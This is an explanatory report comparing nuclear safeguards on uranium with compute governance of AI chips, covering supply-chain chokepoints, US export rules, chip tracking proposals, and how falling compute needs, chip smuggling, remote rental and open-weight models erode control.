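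Many countries have also accepted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement introduced in 1997 that gives the IAEA more information and wider access. The table shows what the two agreements require at each stage.

| Stage | Standard safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Mines and mills | No routine accounting or inspection | Reports on location, operating status and annual output |
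| Yellowcake | Reports on exports and imports for nuclear use | Reports on holdings and on trade for other uses |
| Purified uranium and all later stages | Full accounting and inspection | Wider access for inspectors |

The duties at the mine are light. The protocol published by the UK government (2018) requires reports on the location, status and yearly production of uranium mines, but not detailed accounting for the material. Because Britain has nuclear weapons, its version covers only uranium produced for countries without them.

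### Why control moved from mines to plants

The abundance of uranium is only part of the reason that inspectors concentrate on plants. UN delegates began to give up the idea of international ownership of ore in 1946, when most experts still believed that rich deposits were few. They did so largely because governments and mining companies wanted to keep their mines. Political resistance continued in the 1950s, when India and other developing countries, with Soviet support, opposed safeguards during the negotiations to create the IAEA.

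Inspectors are also more useful at the plants than at the mines. Making the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb took about 4,000 times its weight in natural uranium. A dangerous loss is therefore about 4,000 times smaller at a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, than at a uranium mine. An agency with a limited staff has good reason to put its inspectors where a small theft could supply a bomb. There are also far fewer enrichment and reprocessing plants than mines. Wu wrote in 1972 that IAEA inspectors were concerned more with processing, using and reprocessing fuel than with mining and refining.

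This leaves a gap at the start of the chain. A drum of yellowcake usually holds a few hundred kilograms, so fewer than a hundred drums contain enough natural uranium for a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki. A government with a secret enrichment plant needs uranium that does not appear in the IAEA's accounts, and may be able to get it from a mine or mill where nobody checks the output. The Stimson Center reports that several countries trying to acquire nuclear weapons had exploited the weak controls on ore and yellowcake.

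The IAEA has responded by starting full safeguards closer to the mine. In 2003 it reinterpreted its rules to cover an earlier step in purification. At the Blind River refinery in Canada, safeguards then covered yellowcake once workers fed it into the production line, but not the tens of thousands of drums in storage. By 2015 the agency was considering whether to include some yellowcake also, because some suppliers were advertising a product pure enough to make into fuel without conversion. *Safeguards on uranium ore concentrate?*, a conference paper from Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory, also discusses whether this higher purity means that safeguards should extend to some mines and mills. The Stimson Center expected several countries to contest the change, which would give mill operators new reporting duties and the IAEA more sites to inspect.

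## The same argument applied to AI chips

Many proposals for governing advanced AI start with the chips it runs on, much as the American plan of 1946 started with ore. The argument for this approach, usually called compute governance, has four premises:

1. Building and running the most capable AI systems takes a very large amount of compute, or computing power.
2. That compute comes from specialised chips that only a few firms can make.
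3. Data centres with enough of these chips to matter are hard to hide.
4. Outsiders can count the chips and estimate how much computing they could have done.

If all four are true, governments that supervise a few chip firms can find out who is able to build advanced AI and can cut off buyers they do not trust.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave an early full statement of the case. Its 19 authors came from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, and included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. The paper compared compute with the other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Anyone who has a dataset or a program can give away copies and keep the original, but a chip is a physical object that has to be manufactured, shipped and powered, so a supplier can refuse to provide it.

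More recent work deals mostly with how to put the idea into practice. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to verify and enforce international agreements on AI. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that most AI systems use.) *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews controls that rely on the chips themselves and finds them "technically feasible in principle but unevenly mature in practice".

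### How many chips it takes, and who would notice

Developers train an AI model by running it on enormous amounts of data and adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until it performs well. Running the finished model also takes computing power, especially for a company or government that wants thousands of copies working at once, so chips would still matter to someone who had stolen a trained model.

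The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip often used as a unit of measurement, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The table shows how long different numbers of H100s would take to reach that total at 40 per cent of their top speed, and how much power their servers would draw.

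| H100 chips | Power for the servers | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 kilowatts | 50 years |
| 760 | 1 megawatt | 1 year |
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 3 days |

A data centre with 100,000 of these chips uses about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. It needs its own substation and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. A group of 760 chips is much harder to find, because it draws about a megawatt, as do many ordinary commercial sites. Sixteen chips fit in two servers, and no satellite could find them. Data centres are therefore hard to hide only if they are large, and an agency that wanted to find smaller groups of chips would need sales records or the right to visit sites.

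Counting chips also gives only an upper limit on how much computing a site has done. It doesn't show whether the owner used the chips to train a model, answer customers' questions or recommend videos. Finding that out requires logs from the chips or an inspector on site.

### Five stages in making an AI chip

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them also controls the later stages. The AI chip supply chain has several. The table lists the main suppliers at the end of 2026.

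| Stage | What it involves | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Laying out the circuits | Nvidia leads. AMD, Google and Amazon also design AI chips, as does Huawei in China |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | Machines that print the finest circuit patterns | ASML (Netherlands) alone |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Building the circuits on silicon wafers | TSMC (Taiwan) leads, ahead of Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (United States) |
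| High-bandwidth memory | Stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Advanced packaging | Joining processor and memory into one unit | TSMC leads, with some capacity at Intel and specialist packaging firms |

Design is the least concentrated of the five. A large technology company can hire engineers and design its own chip, as Google and Amazon have done. But Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on TSMC to manufacture their main AI chips, so competition among designers has not led to similar competition among manufacturers.

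Lithography is the most concentrated stage of chipmaking. Only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which it spent decades developing. They use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the best machines of the older type. A laser produces this light by hitting tiny droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China, although Chinese factories can buy some of its older models.

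In fabrication, the need for money and experience keeps competitors out. A leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and a new operator may spend years learning to make chips with few enough defects to be worth selling. Intel and Samsung, which have the money and EUV machines, have struggled to win AI customers from TSMC.

The last two stages, memory and packaging, became important because an AI chip's processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers. Manufacturers therefore place stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside the processor. Only three companies make this memory in large volumes, and in early December 2026 Amazon was negotiating with two of them, Samsung and SK Hynix, over supplies for its next chip. Packaging joins the memory to the processor through thousands of very fine connections. In 2023 a shortage of TSMC's packaging capacity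 held back Nvidia's output even though TSMC could make enough processors.

A maker of the most advanced AI chips currently depends on all five stages, so governments can hold up production by restricting any of them. Restricting chip sales affects buyers within months, while a country that can't get lithography machines may have plenty of chips for now but will have trouble making its own several years later. Neither restriction affects the millions of AI chips that companies have already sold.

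No government has all five stages on its own territory. The United States has most of the leading designers, but it needs cooperation, or at least compliance, from the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which is another important source of chipmaking equipment. The foreign direct product rule partly solves this problem by applying American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest American controls by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that this rule still applies worldwide to advanced chips.

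### What American export rules now cover

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Its newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The table combines the main requirements in the rule's text with those that Morrison Foerster describes.

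| Destination of the advanced chips | When the exporter needs a licence |
|---|---|
| Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo | Wherever the company operates |
| Countries that the United States groups together over national security, missile technology or arms embargoes | For any buyer there, subject to exceptions |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports |
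| Data centres anywhere in the world | If the exporter knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of compute to the companies in the first row |

The requirement for data centres is new. Before November, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent time on them in another country. The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, or some 330 B200s from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. By the calculation above, a company with access to 760 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about a year.

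The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked data centres that work as one. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent just under the limit at each of several unconnected sites, though it would have trouble using them for one large training run. The Bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, because it sees less danger in them. Data centres that were already supplying more than the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

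The rule also tightens controls at the factory. A Chinese firm that can't buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and order them from TSMC. Chip factories and packagers must therefore presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data centre chip unless good evidence shows otherwise. For designers in restricted countries, the new rule accepts fewer kinds of evidence.

At the same time, the Bureau formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere and restricted exports of some models' weights. The government had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. American export policy on AI now focuses more on hardware than the Biden administration intended.

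A licence requirement is not always a ban. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that the government still allows some sales to China of the H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell, but that Nvidia has stopped making them. Congress may go further. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026) describes three bills that Congress may attach to the annual defence bill:

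- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. By Faisal's account, it would also ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would make companies keep track of where exported chips are.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. Faisal reports that they would have 150 days to align their rules with American ones.

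Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for such measures on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). None of the three was law yet.

### Registries, location checks and treaty limits

Export controls try to keep chips away from particular buyers. Other proposals would monitor chips after they are sold or limit how they may be used. All of them assume that advanced AI needs a great deal of compute, since otherwise there would be little point in controlling chips. They differ in how much they depend on the other three premises.

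| Proposal | Few suppliers | Visible data centres | Countable compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Essential | Useful as a check | Essential, for chips |
| Location checks | Essential | Not needed | Useful, to know which chips should answer |
| Treaty limit on training | Essential | Essential until every chip is on record | Essential, for chips and operations |

Sastry and colleagues discussed an international registry of AI chips. Each chip would get a unique identifier at the factory, and its maker and later owners would report every sale. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and compare the chips there with the records.

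A registry of AI chips is practical only if a few factories make nearly all the chips, because the manufacturer has to assign each chip's identifier. Suppose the world makes 10 million AI chips in a year and factories outside the system make 5 per cent of them. The registry would miss 500,000 chips, enough for five data centres with 100,000 chips each. It would also initially omit all the chips sold before it began, unless their owners declared them.

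The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several ways to verify that exported chips have stayed where they should. Auditors could visit, an American company could certify that it still controlled the chips, or the chips could answer a signal (a "ping") from a trusted server at a known location.

The ping estimates a chip's distance by timing its reply. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. A chip in Shanghai therefore cannot pass for one in Kuala Lumpur, provided nobody has copied the secret key that identifies it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20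 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, but the ping doesn't show who is using the chip over the internet.

Location checks depend on the manufacturer even more directly than a registry does, because the manufacturer has to provide the key and the software. If one designer dominates the market, a government can cover most chips by regulating that company. But a competitor not subject to the law could sell chips that don't respond to location checks.

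In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

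Nvidia has since weakened the objection. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company said on 30 November it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track chips for government audits and, according to Voltgrid News, covers 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia gave no starting date. The requirement will probably work best with customers who intend to obey the rules, since smugglers have a strong incentive not to run the software.

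The bill may not lead to pings. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods and gives it up to a year to impose one. "Periodic" audits would meet the bill's requirements. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because owners who know when auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand.

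The most ambitious proposals are treaties that would cap how much compute anyone may use to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have countries move any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Governments would find and secure the chips in their own countries, and international inspectors would check that they had done so thoroughly.

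The threshold is about one fiftieth of the threshold in the American rule on remote access. Sixteen H100s running for a year at 40 per cent of their top speed would perform about 2 × 10²³ operations, a fiftieth of the European figure. Such a low threshold leaves a wide margin in case developers learn to build dangerous systems with less compute, and it makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from many small, unmonitored ones.

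The lower the chip threshold, the more the treaty relies on having few manufacturers with good records. Satellites can help to find a secret site with 100,000 chips, but a group of chips just over the threshold would fit in three servers. To find that, inspectors would need sales records complete enough to show that some chips were missing. At the monitored sites, inspectors would also have to establish what the chips were doing, which counting them can't show.

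### Why supporters favour controls on chips

Supporters of export controls mainly cite national security. The Bureau says in its rule that large amounts of computing power can be used to train and run models that help develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber-espionage. Supporters of the Chip Security Act add that export controls do little if smugglers can evade them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published one supporter's statement that China was "actively working to break the law and smuggle American chips". Nvidia long denied that such smuggling occurred, but Faisal reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged it before the Senate on 3 December.

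Better tracking could also allow more trade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that without better tracking, officials have to choose between broad restrictions, which push foreign customers towards Chinese chips, and generous licensing, which lets more chips reach China. If officials could check where chips went, they could approve more exports at the same risk. The argument is reasonable as long as the checks are hard to defeat.

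Treaty advocates focus on chips for a different reason. Rival governments are unlikely to limit their AI programmes on trust, but they might if each could verify what the other was doing. Inspectors can count chips because they are physical objects, unlike research ideas or software.

Rules on AI chips can also exempt most computing. Phones, laptops and ordinary office servers do not use these chips, and Sastry and colleagues recommended excluding small-scale computing from controls. They also warned that badly designed controls could threaten privacy, harm the economy and concentrate power in whoever ran them. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposes the three bills in Congress partly because it thinks they could make American companies less competitive, according to The Straits Times.

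Few supporters expect the supply chain to stay this concentrated forever, and some see that as a reason to act quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the political window for such controls, which concentrated manufacturing makes possible, "will not remain open indefinitely".

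## How control over AI chips can weaken

Government control over AI chips could weaken in four ways. Chinese firms could learn to make advanced chips themselves. Developers in restricted countries could use chips that companies have already sold, or rent chips abroad. Researchers could find ways to build equally capable AI with less computing power. And developers could spread their work over many small sites or older chips, which are harder to track.

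At the end of 2026, China's chip industry is still years behind, and a few American companies own most of the world's AI chips. But the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling quickly, and export rules can do little to slow that.

### Chinese lithography machines

ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines are probably the hardest part of the supply chain for China to replace. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. It was still years from production, according to a later Reuters report published in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). James (2026) noted in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that the prototype had yet to make any chips in August 2026.

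In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt prototype of one component, the light source. Li (2026) puts mass production three to five years away in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. ASML's production machines have used sources of about 250 watts or more. A wafer needs a fixed dose of light, so a machine with less than a tenth of the power would expose less than a tenth as many wafers an hour, other things being equal.

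A complete machine will take longer than a light source. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, told Jo that the announcements might be meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. Ahn also said that China had announced an older type of lithography machine a few years earlier, and that he had not yet heard of a factory using it in mass production.

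China is now making some progress with the older type. Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has delivered its first five immersion deep ultraviolet machines, which chip factories are now testing, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). These machines put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. The Straits Times reports plans for about 20 more in 2027, while James puts ASML's output at 130 a year. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase warned that making a handful of machines is very different from making ones that run reliably for thousands of wafers.

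Chinese factories already use imported machines of this kind to make AI chips without EUV. The factories expose the same layer of a chip several times, printing part of the pattern each time. Every extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the factory gets fewer good chips for its money. China's own machines would matter most if the Netherlands stopped selling or servicing the imported ones. China is still a large customer, accounting for about 16 per cent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026.

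High-bandwidth memory is another obstacle, because the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024. ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's main producer of working memory for computers, is trying to develop its own version and should receive some of Aishengna's machines. Until it succeeds, a memory shortage could limit China's output of finished AI chips even if Chinese factories made enough processors.

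### How much computing Huawei can supply

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so its output is a fair test of what Chinese industry can do without the restricted machines. Somala and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million from Nvidia. They also estimate that Huawei's flagship chip is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300, and that Huawei's total output of compute is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

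Huawei can improve its chips by making them larger, designing them for the shorter numbers that newer AI models use, and eventually stacking layers of processors. But its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot fit as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can. Huawei plans to bring stacking to its AI chips in 2030, about two years after Nvidia is expected to. Somala and Bye therefore expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, both in the performance of its chips and in the compute it produces.

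If Huawei were four years behind Nvidia, so that its output in 2030 matched Nvidia's in 2026, it would make the equivalent of at least 15 million H100s that year. The whole world had about that much AI compute in January 2026. Export controls may therefore keep China well behind the United States without keeping it below any fixed level of computing power.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and worked out how many chips that power would run. Their estimate was about 81,000 H100-equivalents, which probably makes Horinger one of the largest AI sites in China. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, has about 14 times as much computing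 capacity.

At 40 per cent of their top speed, 81,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. Epoch AI has listed xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, though more recent runs may well be larger. Horinger could match Grok 4's total in roughly six months if its chips kept up 40 per cent of their top speed while working together.

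The estimate is quite uncertain. Cottier and Bye give a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a fourfold range even though they could photograph the site in detail. Judging Chinese factories by the chips at Horinger may also overestimate what they can do, because analysts who took apart some of Huawei's 910-series chips, the kind used there, found processors that TSMC had made.

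### Chips that companies have already sold

Even if a government stops licensing chip shipments, it cannot easily recall the chips already shipped. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's stock in January at 15 million H100-equivalents. One per cent of that, 150,000, would be nearly twice the compute at Horinger. The whole stock could be divided into almost 20,000 clusters large enough for the American rule on remote access to apply, or more than 900,000 groups of 16 H100-equivalents.

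The stock of AI chips is growing fast. Josh You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI reports faster growth in 2023, at roughly sixfold, and sees some signs of a further slowdown. Those signs are not statistically significant and may reflect buyers' transition between generations of Nvidia chips.

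Growth on this scale quickly makes old chips a small part of the total. The world's stock of compute grew 2.6-fold in a recent year, by the estimate in Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Suppose a chip registry opened tomorrow and missed every chip already sold. If the stock kept growing at that rate and no chips wore out, the unregistered ones would make up the following shares:

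| Time after the registry opens | Unregistered share of world compute |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 38% |
| 2 years | 15% |
| 3 years | 6% |

The missing chips would still provide a lot of computing, even at 6 per cent of a much larger stock, but their owners would keep falling further behind anyone who could buy new ones. A treaty that capped chip production would lose this advantage, because without new chips the old ones would remain a large share of the total until they failed.

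Governments can also easily identify the owners of most existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that 72 per cent of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Inspectors accounting for the world's AI chips could start with a few companies in one country.

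### Diverted chips and remote rental

There is no reliable public count of the chips smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had been smuggled in the previous year. The low figure would hardly affect the balance between the two countries, while the high one would be enough chips for several sites the size of Horinger.

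Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. ServerNews, a Russian technology site citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October 2026 that Chinese companies would have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s that year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the world had about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, China's tenth was about 3 million, and renting abroad added about a third to that.

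The forecast for 2027 is probably out of date because it came a few weeks before the American rule on remote access took effect. Rental is easier to stop than smuggling because rented chips stay in a known building, run by a company that usually wants to keep buying from Nvidia. The rule will work less well on customers who hide who owns them.

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, names the three American resources that had kept Chinese developers close to the frontier: smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American AI models. In November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved against all three. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may now fall as much as nine months behind their competitors. If the gap widens that much, it will be good evidence that chip controls still matter,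 although the restrictions on model outputs will make it hard to tell how much of the change was due to chips.

### When the same AI needs less computing

Through what researchers call algorithmic progress, developers keep finding better training methods, model designs and data, so they can reach the same level of performance with fewer operations. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is close to a threefold fall each year. The confidence interval ran from about 5 to 14 months, so the true annual fall might be as low as 1.8-fold or higher than fivefold.

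Suppose that training a model takes 10²⁶ operations today and that this requirement falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, the training would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1/27 as many. The table also gives how many H100s could finish the training within a year at 40 per cent of their top speed.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 7,900 |
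| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 880 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 290 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 33 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 11 |

After a little over two years, the run drops below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and fits on 760 H100s, the number at which the American rule on remote access applies. Before the end of the sixth year, it fits on 16 H100s, the limit in the proposed treaty on superintelligence. A fixed legal threshold therefore covers a given ability for only a few years, even if nobody breaks the rules.

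Regulators could lower their thresholds to keep up. To cover the same abilities after three years, the European Union would have to reduce its threshold to about 3.7 × 10²³. But the lower threshold would also cover many developers of harmless models, and a treaty that started at 16 chips would soon have to cover single chips.

The threefold rate is an average over many kinds of improvement and may not hold for every ability. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether they can carry out a long research project. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones, so someone with a few hundred chips would gain less than the table implies.

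Running a finished model is getting cheaper too. Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. These price drops reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers as well as smaller models. The range is too wide to project forward, because over three years the lower rate would cut the price about 700-fold and the higher rate would cut it about 700 million-fold.

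### Why efficiency also helps the leaders

Falling compute needs do not necessarily help small developers catch up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to build a model of a given ability, while the performance effect is that everyone, including the companies with the most compute, can build a better model with the compute they already have. Those companies can therefore keep reaching new abilities first as older abilities spread to other developers.

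The leaders also keep adding compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. After three years at this pace, a company would use 125 times as many operations, and each operation would be 27 times as effective, so the combined gain would be about 3,400-fold. Over the same period, a developer limited to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations would only reach the level that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

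How reassuring this is depends on what the controls are for. The performance effect can preserve a government's lead over a rival, but if the government wants to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's hands, the access effect is a problem because it brings that ability within reach of more people every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that governments should prepare for dangerous abilities to become widely available, for instance by building defences while only a few developers have those abilities. On this view, controlling chips is useful mostly because it gives governments more time to prepare.

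Distillation can shorten that time. A developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, so the developer does not have to rediscover everything the stronger model's makers learned. The method depends on access to those answers, and a company can close accounts that seem to be collecting them. This is hard to do perfectly, because one distiller with a few thousand accounts may look much like a few thousand ordinary customers. The developer still needs chips to train the new model and serve its users.

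### Training across scattered sites

Large training runs normally use chips packed close together because the chips constantly have to exchange results. For a model with 100 billion weights, stored as two bytes each, a full set of updates is 200 gigabytes, which would take 160 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second internet connection. If the chips were split between sites that exchanged updates after every five-second training step, they would sit idle about 97 per cent of the time.

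Researchers have found ways for groups of chips to exchange updates less often. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which each group trains its own copy of the model for a while before the groups combine their changes. In the team's tests, a model trained by eight groups performed as well as one trained the ordinary way, with 500 times less communication. In the example above, exchanging updates after every 500 steps would add only about 6 per cent to the training time.

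The DeepMind team tested small models, so it is harder to know how well the method works at the frontier. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion weights on computers on three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² operations, some 8,000 times fewer than training Grok 4. Decentralised runs have probably grown since then, but the largest companies have also trained models across several of their own data centres, with much faster links than an outsider could rent.

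These companies are still building ever larger single sites. Epoch AI reports that the compute in the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and says that greater capacity at one site makes it easier to train more capable models. If scattered chips worked just as well, a company would have less reason to seek a gigawatt of power at one site.

Scattering the chips does not reduce the number a developer needs, and usually increases it slightly. It therefore makes data centres harder to see but does not weaken the control of the few companies that make the chips. Satellite images would be less useful, but a registry that recorded every chip at the factory would be affected much less. To enforce the American limit on remote access, which counts linked sites together, officials would need to be able to tell which sites were linked.

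Running models is much easier to spread across many sites than training them, because separate copies have little need to communicate. An organisation that wanted ten thousand AI workers could put a few at each site. As developers use more of their chips to run models, outsiders will learn less from looking for large buildings.

### Using older and weaker chips

Older chips can do the same calculations as new ones, but more slowly and with more electricity. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs about a third as many operations per second as an H100 and uses nearly twice as much energy per operation. Someone with cheap power and a lot of space may accept that.

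Huawei is taking a version of this approach by linking large numbers of weaker chips. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack so that each can communicate with any other at full speed. Somala and Bye write that Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips, with fast connections between neighbouring chips and slower ones between distant chips. Programmers then have to arrange the work so that the slower connections do not delay it. China's plentiful electricity helps with running costs, but Huawei still has to obtain enough chips, and restrictions on manufacturing equipment limit how many it can make.

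The advantage of new chips over old ones is growing faster than their speed alone implies. Jason Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Old and new chips that add up to the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore do quite different amounts of useful work, and rules that count only operations would treat them alike.

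### How soon others can download the same abilities

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models without training their own. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. For each open-weight model, he measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well on a common index to the day the open model's weights became public.

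| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but its lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed since its release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Any single figure depends partly on how recently somebody released a good open model, so an average is more useful. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

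The lag is longer on some tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds a longer lag in cybersecurity, one of the abilities that governments worry about most. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers may have trained their models on material resembling the public questions. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

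Even ten months is much less time than China is likely to need to replace ASML's machines. A country or group that cannot buy enough chips to train a leading model may be able to download a comparable one within a year. Some downloadable models already have dangerous abilities. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

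Chips still matter when models have open weights. The best open models took a great deal of compute to train, so restrictions that slowed Moonshot or DeepSeek would also delay everyone who relies on their releases. These developers can also stop publishing their weights. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI systems do more of the research, a country with more chips can run more of these systems at once. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), the writer Dan Wang puts the compute ratio at about seven to one and American laboratories six to nine months ahead.

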